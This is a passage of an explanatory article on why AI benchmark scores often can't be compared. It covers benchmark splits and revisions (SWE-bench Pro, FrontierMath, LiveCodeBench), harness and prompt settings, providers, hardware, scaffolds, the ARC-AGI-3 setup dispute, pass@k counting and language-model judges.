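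Years of choosing models by their scores on the old images don't seem to explain the fall, because the models with the highest scores should then have lost the most accuracy, and they didn't. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the photographs whose labels annotators agreed on most readily, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later traced most of the fall to the matching procedure. Each photograph's agreement rate came from a small number of annotators, so some ambiguous photographs got into the new test by chance. Correcting for this left only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point fall unexplained.

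Much of the disagreement about rankings comes from what each team changed. A new random split changes the training data as well as the test items, and with 140 labels, the choice of training items matters a great deal. Recht and colleagues changed only the test items. A significance test on a single split also treats the trained model as fixed, so it can't show how the model would have turned out with other training items.

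Whether a new test set changes the ranking also depends on how far apart the models' scores are. The taggers all got roughly 97% of words right and often differed by a few tenths of a point, while the image classifiers were spread over more than 20 points. New test items will seldom lift a model over another that was 20 points ahead, but they can easily reorder models with similar scores. All three results are compatible because a new test set can preserve a long ranking overall and still be useless for deciding between the top two models.

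Gorman and Bedrick recommended random splits for comparing systems. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2021) replied in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that such splits still overestimate performance, because the training and test items come from the same source. They preferred several independently collected test sets.

People who compare language models today rarely retrain them, so their situation is closer to that of the ImageNet study, but the gaps they care about are often as small as those between the taggers. The programming benchmark *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), for example, divides 1,865 tasks from 41 code repositories into three splits by repository. The public split has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects, the held-out split has 858 from 12 other open-source projects, and the commercial split has 276 from the private code of 18 startups. Scale AI, the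 data company behind the benchmark, keeps the held-out and commercial splits private but publishes scores on the commercial one. Because no repository is in two splits, learning the conventions of one project does not help a model on another split.

According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, two leading models of the time did worse on the commercial tasks:

| Model | Public split (731 tasks) | Commercial split (276 tasks) |
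|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% |

GPT-5 leads by three tasks on the public split and Claude leads by eight on the commercial split, but this reversal is weak evidence of a real difference between the models. The gap on the commercial split is roughly the size of its standard error, which is about 3 points if the two models' results are independent. GPT-5's drop of 8.2 points from the public to the commercial split is harder to attribute to chance, at about three standard errors, while Claude's drop of 4.9 points is under two.

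Scale Labs attributes the lower scores to code that the models had not seen. The startups' tasks may also be harder, and the scores alone don't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a score on the commercial split is not a substitute for one on the public split.

### An audit and several repairs

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended replacing that benchmark with SWE-bench Pro. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro's public split were broken.

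OpenAI first used an automated filter to check the tasks, the tests and models' attempts, and the filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks in their own software environments, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27% of the 731). In a parallel review, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and they counted 249 as broken (34%). The estimate of 30% lies between the two results. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter passed, so the audit may have missed some broken ones.

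In one task, the instructions specify a table of contents format with a single space at the start of a line, but the hidden tests require two spaces, so a model that follows the instructions exactly fails. In other tasks, the tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution passes.

Readers can't correct an old score by dividing it by 0.7, because some flaws raise scores and others lower them. The best model on the public split had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, so the model must have passed at least about 75 broken tasks, a third of all the broken ones. It may have passed some because their tests were lax and others by guessing an unstated requirement. It may also have remembered solutions. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI attached a warning about memorisation to GPT-5.5's SWE-bench Pro score in its launch post.

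Ganhotra also points out that OpenAI published its finding without the labels for individual tasks. Other teams therefore had to decide for themselves what to remove. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training programming agents, removes only tasks for which somebody has published specific evidence. It removes 112 tasks based on another public audit and one based on OpenAI's, and calls the remaining 618 tasks Pro-618.

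Scale AI carried out a much larger revision with Reflection AI, described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). In it, 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging problems that AI agents and a human auditor had flagged. The team discarded 89 tasks and repaired 391, leaving 642 in the new version. The most common repair was to the files that control grading, and the next most common was adding a missing requirement to the instructions. The engineers did not loosen hidden tests to fit the instructions, and they discarded nearly all the tasks whose tests were at fault. After an engineer edited instructions flagged in the audits, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution had to solve the task from the new text.

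One task asks for a program that lists installed Mac applications, and its hidden test requires the name "Sample", but agents had produced "Sample.app". None of the agents that Dan and colleagues had tried on the old version solved it. Once a single sentence in the instructions told agents to drop the ending, all five systems solved it. Repairing the grader also changed results, even when the agents' work stayed the same. The old grader could not install its tests if an agent had edited the same data file, so two models lost 44 runs between them.

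On the new version, Claude Opus 5 solves 638 of the 642 tasks, or 99.4%. The rise from 80.3% does not reflect progress in AI alone. If the model that scored 80.3% had failed all 89 of the discarded tasks, removing them would lift its score to 587 out of 642, or 91.4%, without any change in what it can do. If it had passed all 89, its score would fall to 77.6%. The remaining difference comes from some mixture of repaired tasks, a repaired grader, stronger models and different software around them.

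Some changes in the new version can lower models' scores. Dan and colleagues also blocked internet access during each attempt, so agents could no longer look up the real project's solution. They describe another team's revision, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, which blocks code-hosting sites and refines 102 tasks. With those sites blocked, 186 of one model's earlier passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes. A reader who knows only that a score comes from a "cleaned" SWE-bench Pro therefore can't tell whether cleaning raised or lowered it.

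By late 2026, a paper reporting a score on SWE-bench Pro could mean any of the following sets, as well as *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*:

| Set | Tasks | Relation to the original public split |
|---|---|---|
| Public split | 731 | The original |
| Held-out split | 858 | Other repositories, no published scores |
| Commercial split | 276 | Other repositories, private code |
| Pro-618 | 618 | 113 tasks removed |
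| V2 | 642 | 89 tasks removed and 391 repaired |
| V2 Hard | 51 | Part of V2 |

The choice of split matters even within V2. Dan and colleagues built the Hard split from tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 5 on the full V2, with 94.9% against 93.2%, but on the Hard split it solves 30 of the 51 tasks and Claude solves 45. This reversal is far larger than the one between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and is unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly every current system solves most of the tasks in the full set, so a large weakness on hard tasks barely affects the overall score.

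### FrontierMath's changing versions

A benchmark can change often while keeping the same name. Epoch AI gave FrontierMath five new version numbers between 13 November 2025 and 23 January 2026, according to its change log. Two of them mark only upgrades to the software that runs the tests.

In the November change, Epoch AI kept the same problems but raised the limit on tokens, the pieces of words that language models read and write, tenfold to a million per problem, because more and more models were running into the old limit. It re-ran only a selection of recent, high-performing models, so the older scores of the rest still came from the smaller limit. The change makes no difference for a model that had always finished well within the old limit. A model that was often cut off might have scored higher with the new one, but readers can't tell from a score alone which case applies.

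In January, Epoch AI found errors in two of the 48 private problems in Tier 4. One error was in the grader, so Epoch AI re-graded the answers it had already collected and found that five model configurations had solved the problem. The other error was in the problem statement, so Epoch AI had to run models again on the corrected problem. It re-ran only models that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and two configurations of GPT-5.2 solved the problem.

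Each of these problems is worth 2.1 points, so the two corrections could raise a model's score by about 4 points. Two people who correctly copied GPT-5.2 Pro's Tier 4 score from the website, one in December and the other in February, could therefore publish different figures.

The June 2026 revision was much larger. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, which together make up the 42% with errors. The table shows how much of the original benchmark remains.

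| Set | Problems in v1 | Corrected | Removed | Unchanged | Problems in v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 172 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 31 | 43 |

The old and new versions of Tiers 1–3 share only 172 unchanged problems. Neither of o3's disputed scores is a fair baseline for a model tested after June, and adding a fixed number of points would not make it one. Correcting a wrong answer key helps only the models that had solved the problem, so a strong model may gain a lot from the revision, while one that fails almost everything will gain little. The fairest comparison of an old model with a new one would use only the unchanged problems and give both models the same token budget.

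### Benchmarks with a moving date window

Some maintainers change a test set on purpose. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and, as Ganhotra notes, labels them by date. A tester can then use only problems published after a model's training data ended, which the model can't have memorised from the web. The first release had 400 problems, published between May 2023 and March 2024. The sixth had 1,055 and included problems up to April 2025.

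Two papers that report LiveCodeBench scores may have no problems in common, as when one uses the first release and the other tests only on contests from August 2024 onwards. Even overlapping date windows may share few problems. If one runs from January to June and the other from May to October, with the same number of problems each month, they share only a third of their problems. The contests may also have become harder in between, and models that have memorised old problems benefit less from a later window. Either effect can make a newer model tested on the later window look worse than an older one that it would beat on the same problems.

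To compare two models fairly, a tester needs to use problems from the same time window for both, starting after the later of their two training cutoffs. For very recent models, this window may contain few problems, which makes the chance error large. Starting the window earlier reduces that error but adds problems that one of the models may have seen.

### Checking the split, version and training data

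A reader comparing two scores can check both papers for the name of the split, then for the number of items. The count often identifies the split when the name is vague. For example, 500 problems from MATH are almost certainly MATH-500, and 642 tasks from SWE-bench Pro suggest V2. A matching count is weaker evidence that both papers used the same version, because a maintainer can correct items without adding or removing any.

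Small differences in the number of tasks can be harmless. Scale Labs lists GPT-5 at 41.78% on SWE-bench Pro, under looser limits than in its first tests, and GPT-5.2-Codex at 41.04%. The first score is possible with 730 tasks (305 solved) but not 731, and the second with 731 tasks (300 solved) but not 730. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* project page uses 730 as the total when it calculates confidence intervals. One missing task changes these scores by less than 0.15 points, which is negligible next to a standard error of 1.8 points.

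The date of the run matters more than the date of the paper in determining which version was used. A paper from September 2026 may contain FrontierMath scores from May, before the revision, and a table that mixes new runs with results from older papers may contain scores from several versions. If a paper gives no version number, the maintainers' log usually shows which versions were available at the time of the run. If the run date is also missing, the scores could come from any version released up to publication.

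It is hardest to find out what the models trained on. If a research team trained its own model, the paper should state which items it used. For MATH, a training set of 12,000 items is a sign that most of the old test set was included. For a commercial model, outsiders can usually only compare the date when its training data ended with the date when the test items became public. If the items came out first, the model may have trained on them and gained an advantage of unknown size. Ignoring that advantage amounts to assuming that it is zero.

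## How the model was run and how attempts were counted

Two studies can use the same items and answer key and still report very different scores for one model because they ran it differently. This happened in 2023 with LLaMA-65B, a language model from Meta, on the multiple-choice test MMLU. The model scored far lower on the public leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the code used to run the test. Meta had adapted the program written by MMLU's creators at Berkeley, while the leaderboard used one from the research lab EleutherAI. Hugging Face ran several models through both programs and a third, Stanford's HELM.

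### Three MMLU scores for one model

All three programs showed the model five solved examples, then the question, the four options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". The surrounding text varied a little. Only the Berkeley and Stanford prompts began with a line naming the subject. The Stanford and EleutherAI prompts had "Question:" before the question, and EleutherAI's also had "Choices:" above the options.

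The programs differed more in how they obtained an answer. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and each program used these probabilities in its own way:

1. Berkeley's program compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest as the model's answer. If the model thought some other word likelier than any of the four letters, this did not count against it.
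2. Stanford's program had the model produce its next token from the whole vocabulary. Anything but the correct letter was wrong.
3. EleutherAI's program calculated the probability of each complete answer, meaning the letter followed by the text of the option. It did this by adding up the logarithms of the token probabilities. A long option tends to get a lower total simply because it has more tokens, unless the program divides by their number.

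| Model | Berkeley | Stanford | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

With EleutherAI's program, LLaMA-65B lost 15 points and GPT-NeoX-20B gained 7, so no fixed correction could convert one kind of score into another. The ranking also changed, with LLaMA leading Falcon by about 7 points in two of the three sets of scores and trailing it by 4 in the third.

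Scoring complete answers was probably the main cause. No model's Berkeley and Stanford scores differed by more than 2.4 points, even though the two prompts differed slightly. But EleutherAI's prompt was also different, and Hugging Face didn't test the prompt and the scoring method separately.

EleutherAI's contributors soon changed the program to match Berkeley's. Testers today usually let a model write out its reasoning and then read the answer from the text.

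### Prompts and settings today

Harnesses still word their prompts differently. For the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, EleutherAI's harness tells the model to think step by step and by default uses a temperature of 0, the least random setting. One of OpenAI's programs asks for the answer in a fixed format on the last line and uses 0.5. Another gives hardly any instructions and uses 1.0.

The choice seems to matter little on this benchmark, since the differences Epoch AI found for gpt-oss were small enough to be due to chance. With only 198 questions, Epoch AI could easily have missed an effect of two or three points, but it would probably have detected one as large as the 15 points found for LLaMA.

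Settings matter far more when they keep a model from answering at all. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions, using ten models. The code for one of the benchmarks, SecEval, allowed five tokens per answer, but the cloud service running GPT-5.4 rejected any request for fewer than 16, so every request failed. The harness then searched the error messages for answer letters, found a few by accident and scored GPT-5.4 at 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

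Another benchmark, RedSage-Bench, stopped each answer at the first line break. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 writes its reasoning first, so its output was cut off before the answer and it scored zero. Without the early stop, it scored 85.9%.

Two teams can follow the same benchmark faithfully and get different results. The CyberMetric paper specifies a temperature of 1.0, but its released script in effect makes the model always pick the most likely token. For Primus-Merged, a small model specialised in security, switching between these settings changed whether the answer was right on 274 of the 500 questions and moved the score by 40 points. Most of the difference came from answers in the wrong format, not a lack of knowledge.

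As with MMLU, scores on RedSage-Bench depended on how the harness determined a model's answer. Google's Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when the harness read its written answers and 86.6% when it compared the probabilities of the options. Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% with the first method and 59.2% with the second. These two gaps were extreme; the median among the eight affected models was 2.8 points.

A score well below what guessing would give is a good sign that something in the run broke. Gemma-4's 45.7% is harder to recognize as a failure because it looks like the score of a mediocre model. A high score can be just as misleading. On one task, the harness could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, and the benchmark reported 100% because it left unreadable answers out of the total.

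Berriche and colleagues then ran all ten models with one common harness. Nine of the ten moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. How the models were run doesn't explain all of that movement, because the harness also used a language model to read and mark the answers. They present the harness as a diagnostic tool and don't claim that its ranking is the correct one. They also found that the documentation was not enough to reproduce 44 of the 72 settings they checked, so even a careful reader of two papers often can't tell whether the settings matched.

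### Providers and hardware

Many providers run the same downloadable models on their own servers, and the choice of provider can change the score. Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs each and changing nothing else. Scores differed between providers for every model. Some providers returned empty answers or cut answers off before the promised limit. One never received the setting for how hard gpt-oss should reason, so the low, medium and high levels all performed the same. New models, which people most want to test, fared worse than established ones.

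Part of this variation arises because, when a question returned an error, Epoch AI retried it up to three times and then marked it wrong. For its published results, it normally keeps retrying until the errors are gone. A study that tests an open model through a busy provider and doesn't check for errors may still publish numbers like these.

The programming interface can also affect scores. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer-service test, between its own interface and the generic one that most providers support. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Both figures come from companies promoting their own interfaces, and the gap between them suggests the effect depends heavily on the model and task.

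When a model works as an agent, the computer it works on is also part of the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents carry out tasks through the command line. The benchmark recommends how much memory and processing power each task should get. Anthropic's system had treated this recommendation as a strict limit and shut down any task that exceeded it even for a moment. Up to 6% of tasks were failing for technical reasons. Anthropic therefore ran the same Claude model under six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit.

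The score rose by 6 points in total. Raising the memory limit to three times the recommended amount cut technical failures from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, failures fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, because the agent was now solving tasks by methods that needed the extra memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large collection of software packages, which crashes unless they have plenty of memory. Others implement the mathematics themselves and need very little. Models that use little memory therefore have an advantage under a strict limit, while raising it helps those that use whatever is available.

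On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, providing five times the memory raised the score by only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of under 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the setups are documented and matched. This threshold is a sensible minimum, but it accounts only for differences in hardware, and scaffolds can change scores by much more.

### Scaffolds

Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alone moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's, a Chinese open model, by up to 15. One scaffold, SWE-agent, shows the model 100 lines of a file at a time and checks its edits for errors, while others give it only ordinary shell commands.

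Some models can't use an unfamiliar scaffold properly. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that models often failed tasks because they could not call the tools correctly. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% with Brand and Denain's tools, but DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a scaffold called Agentless. The 33% therefore badly understates the model's programming ability.

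*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent. The scores come from a leaderboard by the company Morph, so the runs may have differed in other ways too. The 9.5-point gap is about twice the spread among the six leading models on the standard scaffold, which ran from 41.0% to 45.9%. Anyone who compared the Claude Code score with a rival model's score on the standard scaffold would see a large lead that may come mostly from the scaffold.

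Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They ran three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice with each of three scaffolds. The minimal scaffold had no way to recover from errors. The improved one shortened the agent's history and retried failed tool calls. The full one also made the agent check its own work and let it return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
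|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Going from the minimal to the full scaffold raised each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while the models were never more than 5 points apart on the same scaffold. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the scaffold caused almost eight times as much variance as the model. That ratio is a poor guide to other comparisons, because they deliberately chose three models of similar strength and a very bare scaffold as the starting point. If they had included a much weaker model, the choice of model would have mattered more.

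They also count six cases in which two models swapped places between scaffolds, but three of these depend on a lead of half a point, which is one attempt out of 200. The test shows convincingly that a better scaffold can raise scores by around 10 points, but it can't show which of these three models suits which scaffold.

### Standard and adapted setups

Testers could avoid much of this by running every model in the same simple setup, but people disagree about whether they should. The main example in this dispute is the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and scores it by how few actions it needs compared with people. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. A second setup, the "provider adapter", also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long histories instead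 of cutting them off.

According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% with the adapter. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had shown a similar jump in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists that model's scores at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

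| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The effort level changes the score by 45 points in the standard setup but barely changes it with the adapter. Two scores from the standard setup are therefore comparable only if their effort levels also match.

ARC Prize argues that using the same minimal setup for all providers gives a like-for-like comparison and shows what the model itself can do. It also argues that a truly general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI objected in July 2026, ARC Prize replied that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair.

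OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes the opposite case. The standard setup at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on each move. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. OpenAI points out that ChatGPT and its programming agent Codex use both settings, so the standard score came from a setup that its customers don't normally use. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of GPT-6 Astra later showed the same effect.

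A shared setup can also lower some models' scores more than others'. The adapter raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by 30 points and that of Google's Gemini 4 Argon by 48, from 49.8% to 97.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard setup, 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists it at 97.7%, presumably with the adapter, which would be a gain of 16.5 points. The standard ranking therefore depends partly on how well each model performs without its earlier reasoning.

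Epoch AI warns that developers who can adapt the software around their own models may end up tuning it for the benchmark, which makes a higher score weaker evidence of performance on other tasks. The adapted score is still more useful for someone who will use a model inside its maker's product. A score from a standard setup is more useful for someone who wants to run different models in the same software of their own, provided the setup resembles that software.

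Comparing one kind of score with the other is misleading. GPT-6.2 Astra is 11 points behind Fable 5.2 in the standard setup and 2 points ahead on the *Results* page, but comparing its 100% with Fable 5.2's 81.2% mixes the two kinds and makes it look 19 points ahead. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and says it will label them clearly.

Companies' launch announcements often don't make the setup this clear. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared the tables that several companies published in the same week. On AutomationBench, a benchmark for agents, Anthropic gave its own Claude Opus 5 a score of 26.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 19.6%. Meta's table gave the same models 50.3% and 46.7%. Opus 5 leads in both tables, but a reader who took its score from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol's from Meta would put Opus 5 about 20 points behind. Marie suspects that the companies used different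 benchmark versions, scaffolds, budgets or scoring, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell which.

### Counting several attempts

Even with identical setups, one study may let the model try each item once and another may let it try ten times. If a model solves an item with probability p on each attempt, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, it fails all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k, so its chance of at least one success is

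1 − (1 − p)^k

Papers often call this pass@k. A different rule, majority voting, accepts only the answer that the model gives most often. The table compares the two rules for an item that the model gets right 30% of the time. In the table, a majority means more than half of the attempts.

| Attempts (k) | At least one success | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 16% |
| 10 | 97% | 5% |

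The same model can thus score 97% or 5% on the same item with ten attempts, depending on how the attempts are counted. If a model is right 60% of the time, a vote over five attempts raises that to 68%, but if it is usually wrong, voting makes it wrong more often. Actual voting scores can be higher than those in the table, because the most common answer doesn't need a majority. If a model answers 1815 three times out of ten and its other seven answers are all different years, 1815 wins the vote.

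The two rules also suit different uses. Counting any success assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. A programmer with good tests can do this, and so can an attacker who keeps trying to get past a model's safeguards. Someone asking for the date of an event usually can't, so the single-attempt or voting score is more useful to them.

The formula correctly converts a published single-attempt score into a score for k attempts only if all items are equally hard for the model. For GPT-5's 29% on FrontierMath, it gives more than 99.9% after 32 attempts. The actual figure was 46%, because most of the problems went unsolved in every attempt. In the extreme case, a model that always solves the same 30% of the items and never the rest stays at 30% however often it tries.

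The formula can still give limits in the other direction. The blogger Simon Willison noted that OpenAI had reported 99.2% for GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench, a test of taking compiled programs apart, counting success "within four attempts". If every task was equally hard, the model's expected single-attempt score would be 70%. If it always solved 99.2% of the tasks and never solved the rest, its single-attempt score would also be 99.2%. Any other mix of difficulties would give a score in between. A rival that scored 85% on a single attempt might therefore be better or worse than GPT-6 Astra, and only results for each attempt could show which.

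Some scaffolds make several attempts internally and submit the one that seems best. The grader receives only one answer per item, so a paper can report the result as a single attempt even though the model made several. Brand and Denain recommend looking for the score from one continuous run, which is closer to what people get when they use a programming agent and usually costs much less.

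## How a language model used as grader changes the score

Machine translation researchers learned that two papers can report the same metric but calculate it differently. They compared systems by BLEU, a score that rises with the number of words and short phrases a translation shares with a human reference translation. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) showed that two papers could give the same translations different BLEU scores because the papers split text into words differently. One might keep "rich-text" whole and another might split it in two, which changes the number of possible matches.

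Post scored one system's output on twelve language pairs in several ways. For German to English, a common tool gave 31.2 and the official script of the field's annual conference gave 33.0. For English to Russian, the official script gave the lower score, 32.0 against 33.3. Such differences were often larger than the improvements that papers reported. The number of reference translations mattered even more, and adding a second reference for each sentence raised one English–Finnish score from 22.0 to 25.3. Four of the seven influential papers that Post checked left their settings unclear. To address this, Post proposed SacreBLEU, a program that does the text processing itself and prints a short string of its settings for authors to publish with the score.

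Benchmarks for language models have the same problem whenever a program has to read free text. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) examined the grading code of eight benchmarks that ask multiple-choice questions about images. In one of them, MMAD, a model was asked whether an industrial part was defective and replied, "The object is a nail." When MMAD's code can't find an answer in a reply, it picks the option whose spelling is closest to the reply. Here it picked "Yes", which was correct, so the model got the point. When Hasan and Lwowski marked such replies wrong, Llama 3.2 11B's score on the same stored replies fell from 74% to 52%. Three other models always answered with a letter, and their scores didn't change.

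Marking a reply wrong whenever the scoring program can't read it is unfair, because some models answer correctly in words. A language model acting as judge can read such replies much as a person would. In 127 of 130 cases, Hasan and Lwowski's judge agreed with a human reader about what the model had answered. But the judge's own settings can also change the score.

### Three kinds of judging

In the simplest kind of judging, the judge checks an answer against a reference. On the invented benchmark Dates, the harness sends the judge the question about Waterloo, the reference answer 1815 and the model's reply, "Probably 1815, though it may have been 1816." The judge works out which answer the model settled on, compares it with the reference and returns "correct" or "incorrect". The harness then counts the verdicts. One judge might accept this reply because it puts the right year first, while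 another might reject it for hedging.

Many tasks have no single right answer, so the judge scores the work against a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. Suppose a model has to write a notice telling tenants that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 12. The rubric gives two points for the day and hours, one for the reason, one for a contact number and one for a polite tone. The judge awards the points, and the harness adds them up and divides by five. If the notice says only "Tuesday morning" but is otherwise complete, different judges may give it two, one or no points for the day and hours, which makes the score 100%, 80% or 60%.

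The judge can also compare the tested model's answer with a baseline model's answer to the same prompt, such as "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue". It picks the better answer or declares a tie. The harness usually repeats the comparison with the answers in reverse order and combines the two verdicts. A score of 50% means that the model is about as good as the baseline, not that it answered half the prompts correctly. If the model wins 40 of 100 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 30, its score is 55% when a tie counts as half a win, 57% when the harness drops ties and 40% when only wins count.

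Two scores of any of these kinds are comparable only if both studies used the same snapshot of the same judge model, since a provider can update a model without renaming it. Both studies must also have given the judge the same prompt and handled unreadable verdicts the same way. The table lists what else must match.

| Kind of judging | What else must match |
|---|---|
| Checking against a reference | Reference answers, tolerance for rounding and extra detail, treatment of hedged answers |
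| Scoring against a rubric | Criteria and their weights, scale, any pass mark |
| Choosing the better answer | Baseline answers, order of presentation, number of verdict levels, treatment of ties, any correction for length |

### Short factual answers

Judges should agree most when they only have to compare a short answer with a reference. In their cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same stored answers from nine models. The two judges gave the same verdict on 99.6% of 437,508 answers, and their scores for any one model differed by at most 0.22 points. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the prompt left the judge little discretion. The judge had to extract the model's final answer exactly as written, without correcting or inferring anything, before comparing it with the reference.

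The rate of disagreement limits how far apart two judges' scores can be:

score from judge 1 − score from judge 2 = share of answers only judge 1 accepts − share only judge 2 accepts

If two judges disagree on 5% of the answers, their scores can differ by at most 5 points, and by that much only if the same judge is more lenient every time. Usually some of the disagreements cancel out. The two judges disagreed on 1.6% of the answers from the open model GPT-OSS, but its score changed by only 0.2 points.

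Two judges' scores can differ more when models answer in their own words. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests what models know about the foundations of early reading, used three judges to grade short answers. In English, pairs of judges agreed on 92.8% to 96.4% of the answers, so two judges' average scores on these questions could differ by up to 7 points. In Kiswahili, pairs agreed on at least 97.5%, so the scores could differ by at most 2.5 points.

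A judge's own knowledge also affects its grades. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones and instructing judges to grade by the new reference. All of the judges became much less accurate, often rejecting answers that matched the new reference. If a benchmark's answer key contains errors, a knowledgeable judge may therefore grade some items by its own knowledge and others by the key, while exact matching always follows the key. The same could happen when the key is correct but more recent than the judge's training data.

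Studies use different graders to score short-answer benchmarks. GAIA originally used near-exact text matching. *DAGent* (2026), a paper on research agents, instead used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and GPT-4.1 to decide borderline cases. It did so to grade all its benchmarks consistently, but the change makes its GAIA score less comparable with earlier ones. Cai and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen3-235B to grade GAIA, and GPT-4o to grade BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam.

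One GAIA question asks for an alphabetical list of the countries that saved more than 35% of their GDP in every year from 2001 to 2010. A language model grader may well accept the correct countries (Brunei, China, Morocco and Singapore) in any order, but a text comparison would probably reject them if they weren't in alphabetical order.

The GAIA scores that Cai and colleagues copied from other reports also come without the names of their graders. One of these scores is 75.7% for the model MiniMax-M2, compared with 78.6% for Cai and colleagues' own system. If both scores cover the same text-only questions, the gap is three questions, and a grader that accepted three more of MiniMax-M2's answers would have closed it.

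A revised prompt can change the verdicts even when the judge model stays the same. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a 1,000-question version of SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions. It corrects wrong reference answers, balances the topics and changes the judge's prompt. Regrading the same answers with both prompts would show how much the new prompt affects the score.

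### Scores on a rubric

*EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of office tasks built from real requests by employees of an AI startup. One task is to find and correct errors in two spreadsheets of business figures. Zhong and colleagues ran 32 combinations of model and scaffold on 120 tasks and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the resulting files for accuracy, relevance, depth, usefulness and communication. They also had other judges rescore the same files.

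The judges used the scale differently, and stronger models generally gave lower scores. Zhong and colleagues therefore advise against mixing scores from different judges in one leaderboard. Capable judges still mostly placed the same systems near the top and bottom. The order was least stable in the middle, especially for slides, spreadsheets and other files given to the judge as images.

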